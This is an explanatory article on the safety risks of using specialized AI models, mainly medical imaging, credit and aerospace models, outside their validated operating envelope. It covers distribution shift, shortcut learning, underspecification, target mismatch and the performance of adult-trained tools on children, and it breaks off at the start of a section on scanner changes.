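# Safety consequences of using specialized AI models outside their validated operating conditions

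## What is a model's operating envelope, and how does a model leave it?

A specialized model is an AI model built to make one kind of prediction or measurement, such as whether a head scan shows bleeding, how likely a borrower is to default, or whether a gearbox is wearing out. Before anyone relies on such a model, people test it on particular patients, borrowers or machines, and the results are evidence about those conditions and similar ones. The model's *operating envelope* is the set of tasks, users, inputs, equipment and surroundings for which there is evidence that it works acceptably. Outside the envelope the model may still work, but nobody has shown that it does, and its errors will often look just like correct answers.

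Because the operating envelope is defined by evidence, further testing can expand it without any change to the model. The definition also requires the model to perform "acceptably", and what counts as acceptable depends on the use. A detector that misses one bleed in ten may be good enough for moving urgent scans up a queue but dangerous for deciding which patients to send home.

### The flight envelope

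The term comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of altitudes and speeds at which it should be able to fly safely (NASA, 2026). Engineers predict the envelope, and test pilots then confirm it piece by piece, a process the pilots call envelope expansion. Before the second flight of the X-59, an experimental supersonic jet, NASA planned to start at about 230 mph and 12,000 feet, check the aircraft, go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet, and work up over later flights to about 925 mph at 55,000 feet (NASA, 2026). The X-59 reached its target speed and altitude fairly early. Much of the remaining work concerned other parts of the envelope, including the "low and slow" end, where flying fast and high had not shown how the aircraft would behave.

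An operating envelope can limit combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. The US airworthiness rule on maneuvering (FAA, 2002 edition) requires an airplane to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor (how many times the airplane's weight its wings are carrying) on and within the envelope's boundary. The same envelope helps set the limits within which pilots may operate.

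Engineers have since applied the idea to machine learning, often calling it the operational design domain, the term automated driving uses for the written version. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts with an aircraft's flight envelope, defines a region within it for the component that contains a learned model, and then defines a region within that for the model. A model's region can be smaller than the aircraft's for reasons unrelated to aerodynamics. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters over 25 time steps. Its designers start with the helicopter's flight envelope but allow for narrower boundaries where they have too little data or the model performs poorly. The component must mark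 its output as invalid when the inputs fall outside these boundaries.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) gives a more formal definition. It treats drift, scarce data, contaminated data and degraded resources as coordinates of a single space, and defines a "competence envelope" as the region where guarantees hold for both the model's predictions and the explanations that accompany them. This is stricter than the definition used here, which doesn't cover explanations. Considering these conditions together is useful because a model might work with scarce data or with contaminated data but fail when the data is both.

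### Training data, intended use and average accuracy

A model's operating envelope differs from its training data, the use its maker declares, and its average score, although people often confuse it with one of these. For example, the envelope can differ widely from them in software that reads CT scans of the head.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared Annalise Enterprise, which looks for acute infarct (brain tissue dying for lack of blood) and alerts clinicians so they can read suspicious scans sooner. The maker's declared intended use covers patients aged 22 or older and doesn't specify scanner makes. The supporting tests used two sets of about a thousand scans each, from five US hospital network sites, with patients aged 22 to 102 and scanners from GE, NeuroLogica, Siemens and Toshiba. A 40-year-old's scan from a Philips machine therefore falls within the intended use,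 though the tests included no Philips scanners.

A model's training data can also cover a different range of conditions from its operating envelope. *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* (Buchlak, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an Annalise brain-scan model, perhaps not the version that the FDA later cleared. The model was trained on 212,484 scans from one private radiology group in Australia, all of patients aged 18 or over and all with image slices no thicker than 1.5 mm. Compared with the 2026 clearance, the training set covers a wider range of ages but a narrower range of locations and slice thicknesses, since the cleared product also accepts slices of up to 5 mm. Training a model on scans of 19-year-olds doesn't prove that it works on them; somebody has to test it. A model trained only on Australian scans can still have American hospitals inside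 its envelope if its developers have tested it there and it performed well.

Average accuracy can also hide weaker performance in some groups of cases. The FDA (2023) cleared Rapid SDH, which flags scans that may show a subdural hemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. Its declared use is notification only, for patients over 21. In a validation study of 310 scans, the software flagged 92.4% of those with a bleed, above the study's goal of 80%. But it flagged only 14 of 18 (78%) among patients aged 50 or under, 21 of 29 (72%) where the bleed was smaller than 10 ml, and 15 of 19 (79%) on Philips scanners.

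All three figures are below 80%, but they rest on very few scans, and for the younger patients the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 91%. This is too little evidence to conclude that the software fails on people under 50 or to assume that the 92.4% figure applies to them, so it remains unknown whether the operating envelope includes them.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (Roshan, Al-Shaikhli and colleagues, 2024) tested another bleed detector, Viz.ai ICH, on 4,203 scans from one Florida institution. The detector caught 85% of bleeds overall. In a subset sorted by type, it caught 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 7 of 16 in the brain's fluid-filled cavities. A hospital with a larger share of bleeds in these cavities would get a worse average from the same model.

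### Four ways out

A model can leave its operating envelope without any change to its code or parameters. The examples below are hypothetical, but some of their figures are real.

Repurposing means using a model for a task or decision other than the one it was validated for. An emergency department would be repurposing Annalise Enterprise if it took the absence of an alert to mean that a patient had no infarct. The clearance expressly excludes this use, and the software is badly suited to it because even at its most sensitive setting it missed about 11 of every 100 infarcts.

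Transfer means using a model for its original task but with a new population, site or type of equipment, as when a hospital uses a model for adult head scans on children.

Drift is change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, while the model stays the same. A credit model built during years of steady employment might still be scoring applicants after a recession has changed which of them default.

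The fourth way a model can leave its envelope is through a change in connected equipment or software, such as a new scanner setting that sends thicker image slices to an unchanged model. The Annalise figures suggest how large the effect could be. At the same alert threshold, the software raised false alarms on about 9 in 100 infarct-free scans with thin slices and about 16 in 100 with thicker ones. The two sets of patients were nearly identical in average age and sex ratio. The developer validated separate lists of thresholds for thin and thick slices, but this helps only if the deployed system applies the list that matches the slices it receives.

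Repurposing and transfer usually begin with a decision, so someone could stop and ask for evidence first. Drift happens without a decision, so it offers no such opportunity. A change in connected equipment does involve a decision, but the person making it may be a scanner technician or software vendor who has never heard of the model.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded. It was carrying four Cluster science satellites, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996). The software at fault was hand-written and contained no trained model, but the case is a clear example of transfer. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out the chain of events.

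Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4's. One part of its software aligned the system before lift-off and did nothing useful afterwards. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this part run for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. This feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project team kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

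The code converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed some 37 seconds after engine ignition. The back-up unit shut down. The active unit, running identical software, failed about 0.05 seconds later and began to send diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

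The successful Ariane 4 flights showed only that the unit worked on Ariane 4 trajectories. The Board found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and that nobody had tested the unit on that trajectory. The full-flight simulations used a software substitute for the unit. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. It also noted that the specification listed no operational restrictions, and argued that such a "declaration of limitation", in effect a written operating envelope, should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

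The parallel with trained models is imperfect because the overflow produced an explicit error. The instruction to shut the processor down in response caused the loss of the flight. A trained model that receives an unfamiliar input will often return another prediction without any error, unless its designers have added something like the helicopter estimator's validity signal.

### Harm, and who is in a position to prevent it

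*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, typically human lives, the natural environment or monetary assets. Under this broad definition, safety consequences include missed diagnoses, mechanical failures, wrongful refusals of credit or housing, and large financial losses. A drop in a model's test score is only a warning, because the model can cause harm only when someone acts on its output.

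Khlaaf also insists on separating safety from whether a system does what its designers intended. The Ariane 5 failure is an example, because the supplier of the inertial unit had followed its specification, including the requirement to stop the processor after any error. Harm can also occur within the envelope. Rapid SDH missed about a dozen bleeds in its own validation study, under conditions its maker had chosen.

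All the trained models described so far are specialized. The 2023 Annalise model could report 144 different findings, but all from the same kind of scan. A *foundation model* is trained on broad data and others can adapt or prompt it for many different tasks, so no single task defines its boundary. Khlaaf argues that this makes the safety of models such as GPT-3 and Claude intractable to evaluate in general, and that assessors should examine each intended application separately. The comparison is again with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Assessors should therefore evaluate a *deployment*, meaning one model put to one use in one setting, with its software, instructions, permissions and users.

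The *developer*, who makes the model, and the *deployer*, who puts it to use in a particular setting, share responsibility for a deployment. For Rapid SDH, the developer is iSchemaView and the deployer is any hospital that installs the software. The developer knows which patients and scanners the tests covered, while the hospital knows which scanners it owns, how old its patients are and what its staff do when no alert appears. Telling whether a deployment lies inside the envelope requires both sets of facts. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer, but the people who tested the model may still not be the ones who decide what to use it for.

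## Why do models fail outside the conditions they were validated for?

A model's validation score depends on the mix of cases in the tests. Statisticians describe this mix with a *joint distribution*, P(x, y), the probability of an input x (such as a particular head scan) occurring with an outcome y (a bleed or no bleed). A *distribution shift* is any difference between the joint distribution in the tests and the one in use.

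How much damage a shift in conditions does also depends on what the model learned in training, and an ordinary test score is a poor measure of that.

### Three basic shifts

There are two equivalent ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

P(x) is how common each kind of input is. P(y) is how common each outcome is, such as the prevalence of a disease. P(y | x) is the chance of an outcome given the input, such as the chance that a patient with a particular scan has a bleed. P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs given the outcome, such as the range of scans seen in patients with a bleed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies dataset shifts by which of these factors change and which stay fixed.

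In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y | x), does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then tell them apart in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier had no cartoons to learn from. A model that had learned the correct P(y | x) for every possible input would need no correction, but real models are accurate mainly on inputs like their training examples.

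In *prevalence shift*, also called label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a disease becomes rarer, but the people who have it look the same on a scan as before. Assuming that P(x | y) stays fixed is often reasonable in medicine because diseases cause symptoms, not the reverse.

In *concept shift*, the same input comes to predict a different outcome. Psychiatrists might revise the criteria for a diagnosis, or a recession might raise the default risk of borrowers whose applications look the same as last year's. Prevalence shift also changes P(y | x) as a side effect, but P(x | y) stays the same, whereas concept shift changes both and so leaves no fixed factor to base a correction on.

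Using a model can itself cause a shift. In a hypothetical case from the same textbook chapter, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords without having become more creditworthy, so their shoes no longer help predict who will repay.

### The same test at two prevalences

Suppose a test flags 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Both figures depend only on P(x | y), so a pure prevalence shift leaves them unchanged. It does change the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct:

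PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a group of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 20%, 200 have the disease. The test flags 180 of them and 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so the PPV is 180/260, or about 69%. At a prevalence of 2%, the test flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. The PPV falls to 18/116, or about 16%, which means more than five false alarms for every correct one.

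Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. At 20% prevalence, 20 of the 740 patients who test negative have the disease, compared with 2 of 884 at 2% prevalence. So moving this test to a low-prevalence group might be fine if doctors use it to rule the disease out, but harmful if they treat everyone who tests positive.

The AUROC, a common summary score, would not show this change. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It too depends only on P(x | y), so it is the same at both prevalences.

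### Which shifts are visible without the outcomes?

Hospitals and lenders often learn the true outcomes late or never, so they may have to detect shifts without them. They can in principle detect a change in P(x) by comparing new inputs with earlier ones. They can't observe a change in prevalence directly, but they can estimate it from the model's outputs if P(x | y) has stayed the same. In the example above, the share of patients flagged falls from 26% to 11.6%. Since that share equals 0.9 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence), the new prevalence must be 2%.

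P(y | x), the probability of a label given an input, can change without any visible change in the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The pictures don't change, but a previously perfect classifier now gets every answer wrong.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this. Even someone who knows the original joint distribution and the new inputs perfectly can't work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without an assumption that determines the new P(y | x). Different assumptions can fit the same inputs and give different accuracies.

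In the example, if the share of flagged patients fell to 11.6% because the disease became rarer, the PPV is 16% and the test is wrong for 10% of patients. If it fell because fewer patients have suspicious results, but a given result still implies the same chance of disease, the PPV is still 69% and the test is wrong for about 6% of patients. This second case is covariate shift with the test result as the input. The alarm rate is the same in both cases, so the hospital needs either some true outcomes or outside knowledge of why the rate fell to tell which case applies.

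Misidentifying the cause of a dataset shift can make a model's predictions worse. The usual fix for prevalence shift is to rescale the model's outputs, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that this may badly distort the predicted probabilities if the real cause is a new scanner.

Real shifts also rarely involve only one kind of change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyzes covariate shift and prevalence shift that happen one after the other, partly because critics have found either assumption too simple on its own. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of an employment prediction model trained on data from West Virginia, which is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. To separate the causes, the method compares the model's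 errors in the two states on the kinds of people who live in both. A difference in those errors points to a change in P(y | x), and the rest of the accuracy drop comes from the different mix of people.

A model's performance can also decline over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients at the same Boston hospital. Shift lowered AUROC most for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a loss of 0.090 by 2017–2019. This meant about one more missed case in 100 typical admissions, 11 of them with sepsis. The rate of sepsis had fallen only from 12.7% to 10.6%, and a change in prevalence alone would not affect AUROC, so something else about the patients, their care or their records must have changed. Adding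 data up to 2016 to the training set helped somewhat. Several techniques designed to make models robust to such changes did no better than ordinary training on the same data.

### Shortcut learning

A shift is especially damaging to a model that relies on a feature linked to the outcome only in its training data. Researchers call this reliance *shortcut learning*. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy older men, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease.

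In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well neural networks detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospitals they weren't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then compared each model's AUROC on new patients from its training sites with its AUROC at the other sites.

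| Training data | AUROC on new patients from the same source | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those figures are rough, and the declines there for the two single-site networks could be due to chance. The score of 0.931 on the combined data is suspicious because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The likely reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, so knowing which hospital an image came from helped a great deal in the combined data. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

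Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians often place a metal marker in the corner of the image, which reveals the hospital, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

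This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained models on groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who looked only at internal tests would therefore have picked the model that did worse in Indiana.

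Pneumonia prevalence also differed greatly between the study's sites. With alert thresholds set to catch 95% of cases at each site, the Mount Sinai network had a PPV of 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. Its specificity also fell, from 43% to 18%, but the lower prevalence at the NIH would have cut the PPV to about 2% even without that drop. Some of the gap in prevalence may come from labeling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

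External validation, which tests a model on data from places or periods not used to build it, can expose a shortcut that works only at certain hospitals, but it is less useful for finding one that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays showing a collapsed lung often also show the chest tube used to treat it. A model that detects tubes might pass tests at many hospitals and then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

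Many developers haven't even done external tests. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 medical imaging studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that many relied on internal validation.

### Shortcuts in newer models

In pathology, where models analyze images of tissue samples, the problem persisted in 2025 even in newer, larger models trained on far more data than Zech's networks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten publicly available foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The models' internal representations of an image identified the medical center it came from more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. This also affected diagnosis. When classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of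 other cancer types from the same center.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports in its review of this research that the center could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models. Biological features outweighed confounding ones in only one model, and only marginally. Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust. But correcting for differences in tissue staining and between batches of images, even in combination, didn't eliminate the drop in performance between centers.

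General-purpose models can rely on a different kind of shortcut. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models of the time on six medical benchmarks. The models often answered questions about an image correctly with the image removed, and their answers changed when the prompt was trivially altered. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can read scans. Newer models may behave differently.

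*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven more recent systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on 32 edge cases from real patients. The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations (21%), and none passed more than a quarter of its cases. But the cases are hard, so the low scores could reflect their difficulty rather than a shift away from familiar conditions.

### Underspecification

In Zech's combined data, using the hospital as a clue made the network more accurate on the training sites, so better optimization would not have removed the shortcut. In other cases, the training data don't favor one way of solving the task over another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on new data from the original conditions. An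 arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (a number that controls the random choices in training), may determine which of these models the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training. Their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types, but it differed clearly on the fifth.

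The effect was larger in ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times with different seeds. The 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the usual test did little to predict which models would do best on the pixelated photographs, so choosing the top scorer would not have solved the problem. A larger classifier with much more training data averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs and varied by only 0.8 points, though the researchers varied only the final stage of its training.

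Validation evidence therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains the model with the same code and data and gets the same test score, the conditions under which it works reliably may still have changed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check the behavior that matters in use, such as accuracy on images from an unfamiliar camera or for each group of patients.

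### Target mismatch

A model can also perform as well as it did in validation and still do harm, because it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The extra care was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

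The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrollment in the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally sick White patients, so a low predicted cost did not reliably indicate low need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

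This can happen without any of the three shifts. If y is cost, then P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) can all stay as they were in validation, and the model can still predict cost accurately. But the decision depends on need, which is a different outcome. More validation against cost would only have added to the false reassurance. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost model. In operating-envelope terms, using a cost model to judge need is repurposing.

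According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to change what the model predicted. The new version combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Silent failure

These failures are often hard to notice because the output looks normal. A standard classifier divides 100% of its probability among the answers it was trained to give, so a head-scan model given a picture of a knee will still assign some probability to a bleed. The model's confidence isn't a dependable warning either. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks whose confidence matches their accuracy on the original data generally lose that match on new data.

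Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the true outcomes, which would expose a model's errors, are often delayed or absent. Operators therefore monitor the inputs, but a change in the inputs doesn't show how the model is affected. It may not even mean that the population has changed, because a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same pattern.

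AI that reconstructs medical images can fail in a way that even an expert will miss. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delfino and four colleagues at the FDA, writing in a personal capacity, give the example of a brain MRI with a simulated lesion. At four times the normal scan speed, the lesion was visible in both a conventional reconstruction and an AI one. At eight times the normal speed, it vanished from both. The conventional image was obviously poor, so a radiologist would have known to distrust it, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis. A standard numerical measure of error didn't reveal the problem either, because the AI image without the lesion scored better than the conventional image from the slower scan, where the lesion was visible.

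A similar problem has occurred with real patients. Delfino and colleagues cite a study in which three readers rated the quality of AI-reconstructed CT images slightly higher than that of conventional ones (3.6 vs. 3.4 out of 5), but detected only 136 of 161 liver metastases (84.5%) in the AI images, compared with 159 (98.8%) in the conventional ones. The AI images also used a lower dose of radiation, so the study can't establish how much of the drop in detection was due to the AI. But the quality scores didn't reflect this drop, and a radiologist who doesn't know that AI produced an image has even less reason to suspect a problem.

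## What has happened when medical imaging models left their validated conditions?

Developers build and test most medical imaging models on adults, but many of the hospitals that install them also treat children. Using an adult model on a child takes it outside its validated conditions.

### Adult models used on children

In 2022 the American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, warned the public that AI triage tools could put children at risk. These tools check each scan as it arrives and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. Accounts of what had gone wrong differ. According to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, the warning concerned a tool that failed to detect a brain bleed in a child. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (2022),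 Marla Sammer, who chairs the ACR's working group on pediatric AI, instead relayed anecdotes from hospitals that ran their triage AI only on adults. In at least a couple of instances, staff saw no alert on a child's scan and assumed the software had checked it and found nothing, when it had never run.

The two accounts could describe separate events. Neither names a hospital or says what happened to the child, so they are evidence that such failures occur, but not of how much harm the failures cause.

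The two accounts also call for different remedies. If the tool ran and missed the bleed, someone needs to test it on children and perhaps retrain it. If it never ran, the model stayed within its validated conditions and the staff misread the lack of an alert, so restricting the tool to adults, as the hospital had already done, could not solve the problem.

Restricting a tool to adults can create a new risk. In *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), Joseph Cavallo, a radiologist at Yale, says that a tool that flags urgent scans only in adults may push children with the same condition down the queue. The Royal College of Radiologists illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will flag it, and the report arrives hours late. The hypothetical department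 responds by keeping the tool for adults and moving every child's head scan to the top of the list.

In 2022 Sammer knew of no study showing that AI trained on adults worked equally well on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies that had applied unmodified adult models to young patients, and 18 reported worse performance. The largest drops were in detecting lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. Sensitivity was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children.

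Those ranges combine different tools and tests. The table gives some of the review's individual comparisons. The Dice score measures how well a model's outline of an organ or lesion overlaps with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Task and measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT, traditional detector (sensitivity) | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Lung nodules on CT, deep-learning detector (sensitivity) | 95.5% | 53.1% |
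| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Abdominal organs on CT (Dice) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Stroke damage on brain MRI, best model (Dice) | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Thyroid nodules on ultrasound (AUROC) | 0.922–0.938 | 0.913–0.929 |

Both lung nodule rows come from one study that tested the same two detectors on adults and children. The deep-learning detector was clearly better than the other in adults but clearly worse in children, so a children's hospital that chose between them using adult scores would have picked the wrong one.

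Age may not be the direct cause, though. The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm, and the researchers attributed the drop to this difference. A test of a commercial Siemens detector on 30 patients aged 12 to 18 also suggests that nodule size matters. On CT slices 1 mm thick, the detector found 39% of all nodules, but 68% of those large enough for the software's limits. On 3 mm slices, the figures were 26% and 49%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from nodules that the product isn't designed to find in patients of any age, although even without them it did worse than most adult results.

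"Children" is also too broad a category, because a tool's envelope might well include a 12-year-old and exclude a baby. A commercial chest X-ray tool that its vendor reports to be 97–99% accurate in adults was 87.5% accurate on 2,273 X-rays of children, and 81.5% of its wrong results were in children aged two or under. Excluding that age group and the tool's findings of an enlarged heart raised accuracy to 96.9%. Other models have the enlarged-heart problem too. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025) tested classifiers trained on four adult datasets. Among healthy children under 11, the classifiers raised more false alarms the younger the child was, whichever dataset they were trained on. Adjusting the images' contrast to match didn't help.

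An average over all ages can hide poor performance in one age group. In a later study of the same chest X-ray tool, its AUROC in children was at least 0.973 for each of four conditions. But at the standard alert threshold, it detected only half the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in children aged two or under. Lowering the threshold raised this to 60%, which is still poor for a condition that can be an emergency.

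Errors in outlining organs matter for treatment as well as diagnosis, because radiotherapy planners use the outlines to limit the dose to healthy organs. Laborie and colleagues describe a test of a commercial outlining tool on scans of children having radiotherapy to the brain and spine. The tool often left out the lower esophagus and cut off part of the kidneys. If nobody corrected such an outline, the planner could underestimate the dose to the missing part.

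Retraining can fix much of this where there are enough children's scans. One model trained on adults had Dice scores between 0.07 and 0.65, depending on the organ, in children aged two or under. Versions whose training data included children scored at least 0.78 for every organ in every age group.

Some models were exceptions to the general decline. The thyroid model in the table did about as well in children as in adults. A commercial tool for outlining organs in the head and neck also showed no significant difference between the two groups, but it failed badly in both when patients lay in unusual positions, with Dice scores of 0.0–0.1 for some organs.

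The most encouraging result comes from the kind of tool that prompted the ACR's warning. Cavallo, Sammer and their colleagues ran Aidoc's brain-bleed triage software, which the FDA has cleared for adults, on 1,996 head scans of children aged 6 to 17. Hall reports 94.2% sensitivity, 94.7% specificity and a positive predictive value of 62.5%. By those figures, about 170 of the scans showed a bleed and the software missed about ten. This is evidence for extending the software's validated conditions to these ages. The study didn't include children under six, and the youngest patients had the worst results with other tools. It was also retrospective, so it can't show whether children would get faster treatment, which Sammer considers more important than the accuracy figures.

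The reviewed studies draw on only 16 separate sets of patients, half of them from a single center, and Laborie and colleagues rated most of the studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients. The exact size of any one drop in performance is therefore uncertain. The finding that results were worst in the youngest children is better supported, because it appears across several tasks and types of scan.

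### What the labels tell hospitals about children

A hospital that wants to know whether a tool suits children often can't find out from its label. Published counts differ because they count different things:

- *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) found that 4.4% of AI devices had labels specifically for patients aged 0 to 17.
- An analysis of 876 FDA-authorized devices, cited in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (2026), found that 17% had labels that explicitly allowed use in children.
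- Among radiology devices alone, Laborie and colleagues cite a review in which only 4 of 213 had clear labels for pediatric use.
- The Royal College of Radiologists puts the share of devices whose suitability for children is unclear at 41%.

Even a label that allows use in children is weak evidence that a tool works on them. Laborie and colleagues found that only 28 of 149 AI devices with such labels in 2024 had validation data that included children. For another 99, there was no information. The remaining 22 had validation data only from adults, so their intended use is wider than their operating envelope.

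The ACR's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* calls for every label to state the ages of the people the device was tested on and the ages it suits, and to warn if the FDA hasn't cleared it for children. Until that happens, the British college advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor of which patients and uses it has validated the tool for.

### Changes to scanners and software

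A model designed for adults can also operate outside its validated conditions when it reads adult scans. Mia, a breast-screening model, did so in two ways in a study that used past mammograms and did not affect anyone's care.

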